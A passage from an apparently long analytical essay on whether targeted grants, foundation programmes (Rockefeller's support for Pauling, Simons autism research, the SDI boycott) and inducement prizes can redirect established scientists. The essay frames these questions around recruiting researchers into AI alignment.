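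The ratio of σ to φ is an exchange rate between distance and money. Myers expresses it as an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that a 10% increase in expected funding leads a scientist to change direction by about 1%. In the 2018 version of the paper, Myers concluded that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. A year later, Myers wrote that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%, more than any common NIH grant provides. These appear to be the same estimate, because at an elasticity of 0.1 a 30% change requires 300% more money, which is a fourfold increase.

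### What a fourfold increase buys

In his appendix, Myers uses an example to show how far one standard deviation is. He starts with a 2016 trial of Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys and asks what the researchers might study next. He then chooses three other published papers to represent possible next projects, based on the typical distances between NIH applicants' old and new work.

| Possible next project | Distance from the Zika trial |
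|---|---|
| A trial of a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys | One standard deviation closer than average |
| A DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus in rhesus monkeys | Average |
| A new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses | One standard deviation further than average |

Myers estimates that a Zika researcher would need about four times the usual funding to be as happy working on an immunodeficiency vaccine as on a dengue vaccine. Both projects test vaccines against viruses in the same species of monkey, and an outsider would hardly call switching between them a change of field. A parallel example from economics is a researcher who moves from studying whether large drug companies are better at research to studying alliances between them.

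The immunodeficiency vaccine is only an average distance from scientists' current work, and a 30% change is common in Myers's data. Scientists often make moves of this size without extra pay, probably because they choose new topics that suit their skills, equipment and curiosity. A funder has to pay because it wants them to study a particular topic.

Myers suggests several reasons why redirecting scientists' research is expensive. A piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Specialists also find it harder to judge ideas far from what they know, and they have preferences about their work. His estimate combines these factors without showing how large each one is.

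The price is in research money, and the number theorist in the earlier example valued a $1 million grant at only $250,000. At that rate, $4 million in grants would be worth $1 million to her, so a funder might in principle persuade her with $1 million in salary instead. Biomedical researchers probably value grants more highly, since many can't keep a laboratory running without one.

The price of redirecting a scientist is measured in expected money, which depends on her chance of winning a grant. An average award in Myers's data is worth about $1.9 million over its life. If a scientist thinks she has a one-in-five chance of winning it, her expected funding is $380,000. A foundation that offered her the same grant directly would raise her expected funding fivefold without spending more on the award. This is one reason to invite particular scientists instead of holding a competition, although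 the funder then has to know whom to invite.

### What the winners published

The entry model shows which calls scientists apply to. To find out how the money changes their research, Myers compared winners with equally good applicants who lost. The winners' research shifted towards the call, but the shift faded after four to five years, about when the money ran out.

In his appendix, he follows applicants for only five years after the decision, so when he calls redirections persistent in his later slides, he may mean only that they last for most of a grant. His data don't cover what the winners were studying ten years later, so they are not good evidence that the grants redirected anybody.

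Most applicants to the NIH's targeted calls were already established. The NIH classed only about 20% of them as new investigators, and the average applicant had won their first major grant about eight years earlier. Myers's results are therefore more useful for judging offers to senior researchers than most of the evidence on motivation and pay.

Calls may also have an advantage apart from changing what scientists study. In the published version, Myers concludes that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. In simple averages from the appendix, applicants to calls and to open competitions had published about the same number of first- or last-author papers beforehand (17.3 and 17.5). Afterwards, applicants to calls published 10.3 and the others 9.0. A funder can therefore use a call to find productive people who already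 work near its topic, which is often cheaper than getting others to switch to it.

### Thematic grants in Britain

Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions*, studied 10,475 people in Britain who had won grants in physics, engineering or bioscience. Some held thematic grants, the British equivalent of targeted grants, and others held open ones. Madsen and Nielsen matched each person in one group with someone in the other who looked similar beforehand, which makes it less likely that any later difference comes from the kind of person who wins each type of grant.

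Madsen and Nielsen sorted the grantees' papers into topics according to which papers cite one another, and tracked the mix of topics in each person's work before, during and after the grant. Scientists with thematic grants changed their focus more than similar scientists with open grants, but in announcing the paper on the website Knowledge Pixels, Madsen and Nielsen describe the difference as only slight. When the grants ended, both groups tended to return to their original interests. Thematic grants did not make people's research more varied.

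Scientists with open grants, who had chosen their own topics, also drifted back to their earlier ones. This suggests that scientists treat many grants as temporary projects alongside a longer line of work. If so, returning to old topics doesn't necessarily mean that a scientist disliked the funder's subject or felt pushed into it.

### Rejected applicants in Sweden

A call for proposals can also influence scientists who do not win a grant. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, distinguish between a funding effect, which comes from the winner's new money and obligations, and an application effect, which comes from preparing a proposal. Applicants read about the subject, look for partners and think of experiments they would like to do. If they lose, they may find the money elsewhere or carry out a smaller version of the project.

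Researchers tested whether targeted grants change what established scientists study, using 21 calls for proposals that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research made between 2011 and 2018. The foundation gave them the names of both winning and losing applicants, and they added similar scientists from the same fields who could have applied but did not. They measured how closely each person's papers resembled the text of the call, using a computer model that identifies topics from words that tend to appear together.

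They compared the groups using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another so that any trend common to both cancels out. If applicants' similarity to the call rises from 20 to 26 and non-applicants' rises from 20 to 22, the difference-in-differences is 4.

Applicants shifted their research towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did, but there was no statistically detectable sign that winners shifted faster than losers. The later version, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026), reports the same result, which is not explained by differences in how much people published after the call.

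If applying for a targeted grant itself changes what scientists study, a call for proposals is better value than it looks. A foundation that receives 100 proposals on alignment and funds ten of them might get some work on alignment from all 100 applicants. But the applicants may already have been becoming interested in the subject, and might have moved towards it anyway. Matching them with non-applicants who have similar past papers doesn't rule this out, because the two groups may have had different plans. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have fully separated the two explanations.

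Myers's results suggest that money has some effect, because winners moved closer to the topic of the call than comparable losers did. But the losers could also send a revised proposal to the open competition, and any who succeeded would have kept working on the topic. This would make his estimate of the effect of winning too small.

### Targeted grants in Norway and Switzerland

*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes*, from the Research on Research Institute, examines targeted programmes at the national research councils of Norway and Switzerland. It compares the papers that lead researchers published before, during and after a targeted grant with those of researchers who held ordinary grants. It found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more sudden changes of topic. Researchers in both groups changed topics gradually and by similar amounts.

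An earlier conference abstract, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, reported that initial results suggested a close match between targeted funding and what researchers published. This is compatible with the final result, because funders who choose people already working on a topic will see many papers on it whether or not the grant changed what those people study.

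RoRI warns against concluding that targeted funding does not work. It studied only publications, so it would have missed a patent or a contract with a hospital. The programmes also varied widely in aims and design, so an average across them may hide a few that changed people's research.

### Why the studies disagree

The estimated effect of a targeted grant depends heavily on the comparison group. In a hypothetical case, winners and losers both raise their work's similarity to a call from 20 to 26, while comparable scientists who never applied go from 20 to 22. The estimated gain is 6 if the agency looks only at winners, 4 if it compares them with non-applicants, and zero if it compares them with losers.

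| Study | Comparison group | Measure of topic | Extra change under targeted grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | Losers with equally good proposals | Wording of papers and calls | Yes, fading after four to five years |
| Madsen and Nielsen | Similar people with open grants | Citations between papers | Slight, followed by a return |
| Mancuso and Broström | Losers, and similar people who did not apply | Wording of papers and calls | Yes against non-applicants, none detected against losers |
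| RoRI | People with open grants | All of a researcher's papers | None clear |

Scientists with open grants also start new projects, so comparing targeted grants with open ones shows only how much more the targeted grants change scientists' work.

Relabelling could also affect the results. Suppose a biologist who studies inflamed nerves wins a grant on opioid abuse. She could mention opioids in the abstract of each paper and otherwise carry on as before. Any measure based on wording would show some movement towards the call, especially one like Myers's that gives extra weight to rare terms. When her grant ended, she would stop mentioning opioids and would appear to return to her old subject. Relabelling and a real but temporary project would therefore both produce a brief change in wording followed by a return.

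Citations are harder to disguise, because a paper on nerves will still cite other papers on nerves and be cited by them. The small, temporary change that Madsen and Nielsen found is therefore probably at least partly real. Funders also intend some tailoring. fpol.no's *how project funding contributes to science society communication*, an article in a Nordic magazine on research policy, describes thematic calls as a way for researchers who are already interested in a problem to adjust their work to fit it. Such adjustments change the research more than relabelling does, but much less than bringing in a new researcher would.

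RoRI also found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, while the researchers' work as a whole changed much less. The researchers may have added a project on the funder's topic and continued their other work, or they may have credited the grant for whichever papers fitted it best. In either case, a foundation that assessed its alignment programme only by the papers that acknowledged its grants would conclude that the programme had succeeded.

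The size of the grant relative to the scientist's other funding may matter too. A researcher who depends on a single $1.9 million award has good reason to do the research it is meant to fund. Someone who already has four grants can assign a fifth grant to one postdoctoral researcher and barely change what the rest of the laboratory does. Myers thinks a persistent change may require much larger sums than the NIH usually offers, though his data contain no grants large enough to test this.

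### How scientists change topic without a call

Studies of scientists who change topic without a funding call suggest that targeted grants have to overcome strong habits. Gautheron (2023), in *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, compared the papers that 2,094 theoretical particle physicists wrote in 2000–2009 with those they wrote in 2015–2019. Over this period, the Large Hadron Collider, a giant accelerator that started up in 2010, found nothing that existing theory had not predicted, while new kinds of astronomical observation became possible. Many of the physicists moved into dark matter research, often from neutrinos, and string theorists turned to black holes.

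Physicists mostly moved to subjects that required the least new learning. Gautheron calls some of these moves conversion, in which a scientist uses old tools on a new problem, and others layering, in which the scientist adds new knowledge to the old. Physicists whose collaborators had varied expertise changed subjects more, especially when the new subject was far from the old one, while those with large networks changed less. Many of the most eminent scientists have large networks, so they may be harder to move, but this is a correlation among physicists, and the study did not test how scientists respond to grant offers.

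These physicists had strong reasons to move and did so without leaving particle physics. But Gautheron included only people who published at least five papers in the field in each period. This excluded anyone who left for biology or machine learning, so his study cannot show how often physicists make larger moves.

In *Off the Beaten Path*, Kelchtermans, Neicu and Veugelers (2022) followed 734 researchers at KU Leuven, a large Belgian university, from 1992 to 2001 and recorded when each first published in a new field. Scientists who want to enter a new field may be more likely to seek grants. After adjusting for this, they found that funding did not make entry more likely. Among those who did enter a new field, people with grants tended to go further, but they call this result tentative.

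The Leuven results are a little more encouraging about top scientists. The most talented researchers were no more likely than others to enter a new field, but when they did, they were more likely to choose a distant one. Researchers in more senior posts were more likely to enter new fields, perhaps because they no longer had to worry about promotion. A funder looking for a number theorist willing to try alignment might therefore do better with a full professor than with an assistant professor. The study covers research grants in general, so it doesn't show how these researchers would have responded to a call on a specific topic.

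### From biomedicine to alignment

Myers's exchange rate is not a reliable basis for calculating what it would cost to move a mathematician into alignment, because scientists far from a call almost never apply to it. If one standard deviation costs a fourfold increase in funding, two might cost sevenfold or sixteenfold, depending on whether each step adds the same amount of money or multiplies the cost by four. The data don't favour either estimate. The similarity score is also of little use at such distances. It can't fall below zero, and a number theorist and a botanist would probably both score close to zero against a call on alignment, although the number theorist may have much more to contribute.

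Any figure for alignment is therefore a guess that could be too high or too low. For a mathematician chosen at random, Myers's price is probably too low, because she would be changing discipline, while his scientists moved between neighbouring parts of biomedicine. Few of her papers would count for much in the new field, and she might have to learn to run experiments on AI systems, whereas the Zika researcher would still know how to run a vaccine trial.

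In some ways, a mathematician can move into alignment more easily than a biologist can change topics. She has no laboratory to re-equip and no technicians to retrain, which are a large part of what a biologist loses by switching. Theoretical work on alignment may also let her adapt her existing tools, as the physicists in Gautheron's study did.

Myers's estimate is also for a typical scientist among 140,000, and the few who are easiest to redirect could cost far less. But the studies from Britain, Sweden, Norway and Switzerland suggest that many of these scientists would already be moving towards the subject, and that some would go back to their earlier work when the grant ended.

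A funder could also pay for scientists to change direction. In 2019 Myers was surprised that major agencies spent almost nothing on helping scientists do this, and he knew of no grant for refocusing a laboratory. Agencies expect results, so a scientist who spends the first two years of a grant learning has little to show when applying for the next one. The Simons Foundation's Pivot Fellowship, which began in 2022, pays for this period of learning.

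Most of the grants in these studies were also single awards on topics that the agency might not fund again. A scientist who expects the money to end in four years has good reason to keep her old research going. She might give it up if she expected a funder to support the new subject for the rest of her career.

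## Foundations and governments that tried to bring scientists into a chosen field

Public agencies rarely promise to support a subject for decades, but private foundations sometimes do. The Rockefeller Foundation paid physicists and chemists to work on biology from the 1930s, and the Simons Foundation has paid geneticists and neuroscientists to work on autism since 2003. In 1985 the US government offered far more money for research on missile defence, and thousands of scientists promised to refuse it. Histories like these cover longer periods and more eminent people than most studies of grants, but they have no comparison group, so any claim about what the scientists would have done without the money is partly guesswork.

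### How the Rockefeller Foundation chose biology

In the 1920s the Rockefeller philanthropies gave universities large sums for buildings and endowments and let them decide what to study. The historian Robert Kohler explains in *The Management of Science* that the trustees feared that choosing individual scientists would look like dictating the course of research. The Rockefeller Foundation changed its policy after 1928, and in 1932 Warren Weaver, a physicist from the University of Wisconsin, took over its natural sciences division. Weaver believed that the long-term future of physical science lay in biology. He wanted physicists and chemists to bring their instruments and standards of rigour to biology, and in 1938 he named the new field "molecular biology".

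Weaver had hoped to support physics, chemistry and earth science as well. But the Depression had cut the foundation's income, and its president removed almost everything from the plan except research on living processes. After a few small grants, the trustees ended support for earth science in 1934.

Weaver relied on project grants, which averaged about $6,700 a year and usually lasted three years. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, put the yearly sum at about $125,000 in today's money. Weaver held no open competitions and used no peer review. He looked for suitable people himself and often had some influence on their plans. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, most of which applied a physical technique to a biological problem. In one, the chemist Harold Urey and biologists at Columbia University used heavy water to study living things.

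Raymond Fosdick, a trustee of the foundation who later became its president, warned in 1934 that if a foundation announced an interest in a subject, plenty of institutions would develop a zeal for it. Simon Flexner, an adviser who directed the Rockefeller Institute for medical research, thought that Weaver's plan would tempt scientists to choose subjects for the grant money rather than out of interest. He also suspected that Weaver had approved some projects mainly because they fitted the scheme. These are early versions of the worries about relabelling and crowding out.

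### Linus Pauling's move to proteins

Linus Pauling of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) was 33 in 1934 and already a leading chemist. He had made his name by working out crystal structures with X-rays and by using quantum mechanics to explain how atoms bond (Dunitz 1997, *Linus Carl Pauling*). The Rockefeller Foundation had funded him before Weaver asked him to work on biology. It had given him a grant by 1930, and his *Report on Research* covers another year of its support, from July 1932 to July 1933.

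In November 1934, Warren Weaver told Linus Pauling to expect $10,000 for one year, to use on problems of biological significance (*Letter from Warren Weaver to Linus Pauling*, 1934). Three days later, Pauling (1934) applied for $10,000 a year for three years. He wanted to study haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and thought one year was unlikely to be enough to test his methods on it. He also wrote that he was "anxious to begin applying our structural ideas" to biology.

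Weaver sent the award letter in December (Weaver 1934). The foundation would pay up to $10,000 a year for three years from July 1935, and Caltech would add $5,000 a year. Weaver hoped that Caltech's share would let Pauling spend more of the Rockefeller money on biologically important substances, which implies that he did not expect Pauling to spend all of it that way. At Azoulay and Li's conversion rate, the foundation's $30,000 is worth about $560,000 today, less than a third of the average award in Myers's data on the NIH.

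The professors whom Myers and Tham surveyed would give up little money for a longer grant. Pauling asked for more years because he had a harder problem in mind, and a one-year grant might have led him to choose an easier one. By January 1935 he knew that the money was coming, and he reported that month in *Letter from Linus Pauling to Warren Weaver* that he had already begun experiments on haemoglobin, although the grant did not start until July.

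Pauling changed the substances he studied much more than the questions he asked. He had worked out how atoms fit together in minerals, and now he wanted to know how haemoglobin's parts fit together and how oxygen attaches to it. He also kept working on his old subject. In 1937 and 1938 he lectured on the chemical bond at Cornell University, and he published a paper on the forces between atoms in metals.

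Pauling's new interest lasted. Caltech and Pauling later received a large Rockefeller grant for research on the border between chemistry and biology, according to Oregon State University's chronology of his life. In a second letter to Weaver (1944), Pauling proposed a post-war programme on protein structure with perhaps twenty more full-time assistants. Weaver (1944) was interested but doubted that Pauling could find so many trained people. In 1951 Pauling and his colleagues published seven papers on protein structure, centred on the alpha helix, a coiled shape that forms part of many proteins. He also identified sickle-cell anaemia as a disease of the haemoglobin molecule.

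That is at least sixteen years of work on proteins, far longer than the four or five years over which Myers saw the effect of NIH grants fade. However, the Rockefeller Foundation kept funding Pauling after the first grant, so nobody knows whether he would have gone back to minerals if the money had stopped in 1938.

### Whether Pauling would have moved anyway

Oregon State University, in *New website details Linus Pauling's breakthroughs in protein structure* (2013), attributes Pauling's change of direction to a lack of funding for his earlier work during the Depression, and says the Rockefeller Foundation paid for most of the new research. The foundation influenced both sides of his decision, because it offered him money for biology just as it was closing the programmes that might have supported more work on minerals. In the decision rule, this raises R for the new topic and lowers the value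 of the old one. A funder can do both only if it is one of the few sources of money in a field, as the Rockefeller Foundation was in the 1930s. An alignment foundation can't reduce the funding available for number theory in this way.

Pauling might have turned to biology even without the grant. Kohler notes that Weaver's idea was not new and that chemists had promoted biology as a promising subject throughout the 1920s. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who also worked at Caltech, expected the next great advance in his field to be a chemical one. Pauling said he was eager to begin, though grant applicants usually say so. The historian Lily Kay, in *The Biographer's Picture of Linus Pauling*, describes him as an ambitious and aggressive manager who both shaped the new biology and was shaped by it. A funder could not easily have pushed him around. My best guess is that without the Rockefeller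 money he would have come to proteins later and with a much smaller laboratory.

In 1936 Weaver told the trustees that a considerable part of the programme's money had increased the quantity of research without significantly changing its nature. He also claimed that some scientists had changed their interests in ways they otherwise would not have, and gave seven people or teams, including Pauling, as the best evidence. He had chosen 39 projects by the end of 1934, so he could point to a clear change in only a minority of cases.

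Historians disagree about the foundation's influence. Pnina Abir-Am accepted that it sped up the use of molecular methods in the life sciences, but denied that it built molecular biology as a discipline. Kohler gives it more credit, at least in biochemistry, where most of Weaver's grants went to people from outside the subject. He also describes a new generation of biochemists, many from Rockefeller projects, who had learned to use radioactive and heavy isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them very fast. The foundation had paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. Some of its influence probably came through students who learned these methods at the start of their careers and so had little earlier work to give up.

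Weaver did not try to build up biophysics. He thought able young physicists avoided it because it offered too little chance of a permanent job. Changing this, he thought, would take new professorships, laboratories and years of recruiting, which the foundation was unwilling to pay for in 1938.

### The Simons Foundation and autism

Around 2003 the mathematician and investor James Simons and his wife Marilyn met scientists to discuss autism research. According to the article *Simons Foundation* in Autism Spectrum News, they concluded that few top investigators worked on autism because the field had less money than others. They also learned that a French scientist, Thomas Bourgeron, had just found the first autism gene, which made genetics look like the quickest way forward. Two of their first three grants were for genetics.

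Their programme became the Simons Foundation Autism Research Initiative, or SFARI. In 2006 it hired as its director Gerald Fischbach, a neurobiologist who had studied synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and run the NIH's institute for neurological disorders. SFARI issued its first call for proposals in 2007 with the stated goal of attracting top researchers to the field.

SFARI's budget has grown from about $60 million a year, when it supported 175 investigators, to over $100 million a year, and it now supports more than 300. Since 2003 the foundation has paid or promised more than $725 million to over 700 investigators, an average of about $1 million each.

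The programme attracted well-known scientists, but mostly for work close to what they already did. In 2005 MIT News described projects led by three established neuroscientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Ann Graybiel's team had already cloned some genes that might be related to autism, and planned to find out what two of them did. Susumu Tonegawa, a Nobel laureate, would study the interaction between two genes that researchers had linked to both autism and fragile X syndrome, an inherited form of intellectual disability. Pawan Sinha was developing visual training to help autistic children read faces.

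In the decision rule, C(d) was small for these scientists, because a biologist who studies synapses can study a gene that affects synapses in autistic people without learning a new discipline. This also makes relabelling easy, since the same experiment may count as basic neuroscience in one application and as autism research in another. But if the gene really matters in autism, the funder has got the research it wanted, even though the scientist's work changed little.

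The foundation also paid for people and equipment that a single project grant would not cover. MIT News' *Simons gift to fund autism research at MIT* describes a 2009 gift of $4.5 million for postdoctoral researchers, shared equipment and pilot projects. By then, the Simonses had given MIT more than $10 million for this work over four years.

### Shared families and data

The most distinctive thing SFARI offers scientists is probably its data. Michael Wigler, a geneticist known mainly for his work on cancer, thought that most cases of autism might come from new mutations, which appear in a child but in neither parent. In the Simons Foundation's *A Conversation With Gerald Fischbach* (2020), Fischbach says the programme started with this idea.

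To find a new mutation, researchers read the DNA of a child and both parents and look for a change that only the child has. Everybody carries some harmless new mutations, so one family provides almost no evidence that a mutation contributes to autism. To link a gene to autism, researchers need to find damage to it in several unrelated autistic children, more often than chance would produce. If a particular gene is damaged in one autistic child in 500, a laboratory with 100 families will probably see no cases, while a collection of 5,000 families should contain about ten.

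Few laboratories could recruit thousands of families, so the foundation did it for them. SFARI offers researchers several collections, including the Simons Simplex Collection and the larger SPARK project. When SPARK began in 2016, 21 university clinics and local charities were helping to recruit families, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Behind a New Autism Initiative*.

These collections make the field easier to enter, because a geneticist with no patients can begin work on autism almost at once. They may also help scientists stay in the field. When a grant ends, a scientist loses the salary for a postdoctoral researcher but can still use the data, and other funders may pay for the next project.

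None of this shows how many scientists SFARI redirected. The figures come from the foundation and a university it funded, and they count grants, not changes of topic. Several hundred of the 700 investigators no longer hold a SFARI grant. Counting how many of them still publish on autism would be a useful test, but no independent study seems to have done this. Some would have entered the field without Simons, because the discovery of the first autism genes gave geneticists a reason to. The family collections are better evidence of the foundation's effect, because a single scientist would have had great trouble building them.

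### The scientists who refused missile-defence money

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a partly space-based defence against nuclear missiles, officially named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) but widely known as Star Wars. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* gives the proposed research budget as $26 billion over five years. In the spring of 1985 the programme's office for university research began recruiting, soon received about 3,000 inquiries and publicised academics' enthusiasm.

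Physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois responded with petitions, which later became a single pledge. In the text published by the American Physical Society, the signers call the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and promise not to seek or accept its money. They argue that each participant would lend a university's name to the programme just when the government wanted prestigious institutions to help win support in Congress. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today that no disclaimer could cancel the endorsement implied by an application.

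By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including the Nobel laureates Philip Anderson, Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, Carlo Rubbia and Steven Weinberg. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reports that 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed. At Princeton, 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics had signed by October 1985, according to *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985) carries the names of several eminent computer scientists, including Richard Karp and Manuel Blum.

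Refusing SDI money was a greater sacrifice for some signers of the pledge than for others. One Princeton scientist thought this would probably hurt individual researchers. But a theorist with a salary and a small grant from another agency had little need of the money, and many signers would never have been offered any. James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, said the pledge would have no effect because the vast majority of signers worked in irrelevant disciplines.

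Ionson had an obvious interest in saying this. The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* reports a Cornell poll of 663 members of the US National Academy of Sciences in relevant fields, 78% of whom strongly doubted that the defence could survive an attack and be worth its cost. Some of them may still have been willing to take the money. John Kogut, who helped start the Illinois petition, told Physics Today that few physicists would publicly defend the idea of a space-based defence, even if they were interested in working on SDI-supported projects.

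The programme found plenty of researchers. In the first months of 1986 its university division received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and could fund only 10% of them, according to its spokesman. Lisbeth Gronlund, an organizer at Cornell, conceded that many people were still willing to work on it. These proposals don't show that anybody changed topic. Because they were unsolicited, many probably offered to continue existing work on lasers, materials or computing, and their authors would have looked for the money elsewhere without SDI.

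The boycott therefore changed who took part much more than how many did. Many of the country's most respected theorists had signed, which might not have mattered to a programme that mostly needed engineers but would matter a great deal to a funder who wanted those theorists, partly for their reputations.

The pledge may also have put pressure on people who had not signed. A Princeton physicist who accepted SDI money would have gone against three quarters of the department. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina expressed deep concerns about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues. An organized refusal can make accepting the money more damaging to a scientist's standing (S in the decision rule), even if that scientist has no objection to the work.

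### What long funding can and cannot do

| | Rockefeller and Pauling | Simons autism programme | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10,000 a year at first | Over $725 million since 2003 | $26 billion proposed |
| Commitment | Three years, then further grants | More than 20 years so far | Five years proposed |
| New topic | Old methods on new molecules | Often close to existing work | Often close, probably |
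| Scientists' view of the aim | Pauling was keen | Hundreds applied for the money | Many leading physicists opposed it |

SDI offered by far the most money and had the most trouble with eminent scientists. The other two programmes lasted a long time, asked for fairly small shifts in research, paid for tools that other researchers could use, and had aims that scientists did not mind supporting. Three cases are too few to show how much each of these advantages helped.

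Long-term funding does not by itself keep a scientist on one subject, as Pauling's later career shows. In 1956 the Ford Foundation gave him $450,000 over five years to study the molecular causes of mental disease, a subject he had chosen himself. Ignoring inflation, the grant was worth nine times as much a year as his first Rockefeller grant for biology. He spent much of the money testing his theory of how anaesthetics work, which turned out to be wrong.

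Long-term funding can make a subject easier to join. Azoulay and Li describe how the NIH set up a genetics panel in 1958, recruited distinguished scientists to it, and held symposia that produced standard accounts of the field's methods. Applications in genetics rose about tenfold in 20 years. The panel may explain only part of that increase, because genetics was becoming more exciting everywhere after the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953. But newcomers to a young field need to know what counts as a good result, and a single grant can't provide that.

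Azoulay and Li also point out that a subject may lack researchers because it lacks money or because little can yet be discovered about it. A patient funder can take a long time to find out which. Their example is Alzheimer's disease, where for many years the NIH mainly supported research on one explanation, that clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid kill nerve cells. Drugs based on this idea failed repeatedly, while other explanations received much less money.

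## Whether prizes for solving a stated problem attract leading researchers

A funder that backs the wrong explanation, as the NIH may have done with Alzheimer's disease, loses years as well as money. With an inducement prize, the funder doesn't have to choose an explanation, because it pays whoever solves the stated problem, by any method. A grant pays a chosen scientist in advance, and she keeps the money even if the work fails.

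Entrants for a prize pay for their own work and bear the risk. In 1852 the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered £1,000 for a fertilizer as good as Peruvian guano that would cost English farmers about £5 a ton. According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, nobody won, so the Society kept its money and any entrants got nothing.

In *Prizes versus Grants*, the economist Hanson thinks prizes are often the better way to get scientific progress. Prizes usually appeal partly because outsiders can win them. He suspects that grants replaced prizes partly because grants let patrons and leading scientists decide who gets the money. In 1831 the founder of the British Association for the Advancement of Science planned prize competitions, but its leaders set up grants instead, and most of the money went repeatedly to the same ten insiders. A funder who wants to attract leading scientists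 may care less about whether outsiders can win.

The funder also has to define success in advance, precisely enough for judges to check, and nobody can do that for an unexpected discovery. *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the research by Williams, reports wide agreement that this makes prizes a poor way to support basic research.

### What a prize is worth to a busy scientist

Someone who cares only about money should enter a contest if

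pV > K

where V is the prize, p is the chance of winning it, and K is the cost of trying, including the value of the work the entrant has to set aside. Suppose a foundation offers $1 million for solving a stated alignment problem. The number theorist from the earlier example would need about a year, much of it to learn the subject, and she values what she would give up at $300,000. The other entrants in the table are equally imaginary.

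| Entrant | Cost of trying | Chance of winning | Value of that chance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theorist with a full research programme | $300,000 | 10% | $100,000 | −$200,000 |
| Postdoctoral researcher already working on the problem | $20,000 | 5% | $50,000 | +$30,000 |
| Graduate student with free evenings | $5,000 | 1% | $10,000 | +$5,000 |

The number theorist is the only one who should not enter, despite being the most likely to win. By the same calculation, entering makes more sense for a laboratory whose computers are idle between projects, or a company that already owns most of the necessary software.

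A researcher who spends $300,000 for a 10% chance of winning would need a $3 million prize to break even on average. But a prize that large would also attract more rivals. If they cut her chance to 6%, her expected winnings would fall to $180,000. Even at 10%, she would have a 90% chance of losing her $300,000, and most people would want extra money to accept that risk.

University scientists also need money before they start. Williams cites Stephan's argument that academics may be able to compete only if the prize fits research that someone else already funds, or if they can find an industry partner. This again favours people already close to the problem.

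People do enter contests that look unprofitable. Twenty-six teams competed for the $10 million X Prize for private spaceflight, which a team won in 2004. Together they spent more than $100 million, an average of nearly $4 million each, for an expected prize of about $385,000 if all had the same chance. Some probably overrated their chances, but many must have wanted publicity, a business or the pleasure of building a spacecraft. These benefits belong on the left side of the inequality, and they may matter more than the money to a famous scientist.

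People with better options can ignore a prize. *Prestige and Profit* studied several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts in London between 1750 and 1850. The society at first refused to give prizes for patented inventions, and inventors whose work was valuable in the marketplace typically patented it and bypassed the prizes. A leading scientist with secure funding and a promising line of research is in a similar position.

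The best-known example on the other side is the £20,000 that the British government offered in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison, a clockmaker, solved the problem in the 1750s after decades of experiments, and waited until 1773 for part of his money. But Khan's *Inventing Prizes* lists the Longitude Prize among the often-repeated anecdotes that could mislead people about how prizes work.

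### Medals and cash at English farm shows

Larger collections of prizes are better evidence than anecdotes. The society that wanted a substitute for guano also held competitions for farm machinery at its annual shows, and announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it wanted and what it would award. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, matched the 15,032 machines and implements entered between 1839 and 1939 with British patents. The society made 1,986 awards, some in cash and some as medals. The cash awards averaged only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine.

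Between 1856 and 1872, the society rotated its prize categories on a fixed three-year cycle, so the timing of a prize did not depend on inventors' progress. Otherwise, it might have offered prizes for whatever inventors were already improving, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were. In those years, doubling the cash on offer in a category raised patents there by less than 1%, while each extra medal raised them by about 8%. Among the better patents, those whose owners paid a £50 renewal fee, an extra medal raised the number by 18%.

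These estimates are fairly fragile. Brunt and colleagues found no detectable effect on patents over the whole century. The society often offered cash and a medal together, and some of the medal effects weaken after accounting for the cash. Still, offering more cash prizes attracted entrants more than offering larger ones did, which suggests that inventors wanted to be able to say they had won. Winners could use the society's approval to advertise their machines.

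Brunt and colleagues also tested whether inventors changed categories to follow the prizes. They saw this as a possible flaw, because a prize that only moves inventors from ploughs to threshing machines does not increase invention overall, but a funder who wants to redirect people would welcome it. Of 454 people who entered more than once between 1856 and 1872, 95 changed category, but the announcement of a prize did not make a change detectably more likely. The 2011 version concludes that redirection cannot explain the rise in patents. According to the abstract of the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), redirection explains part of the rise, so some inventors probably did follow the prizes. They were moving between kinds of farm machine, which is a much smaller change than moving from number theory to alignment.

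### How many people should compete

A funder can hold an open contest or invite a few strong entrants. Each extra entrant lowers the others' chance of winning, which gives them less reason to try hard, but also raises the chance that somebody finds a very good answer.

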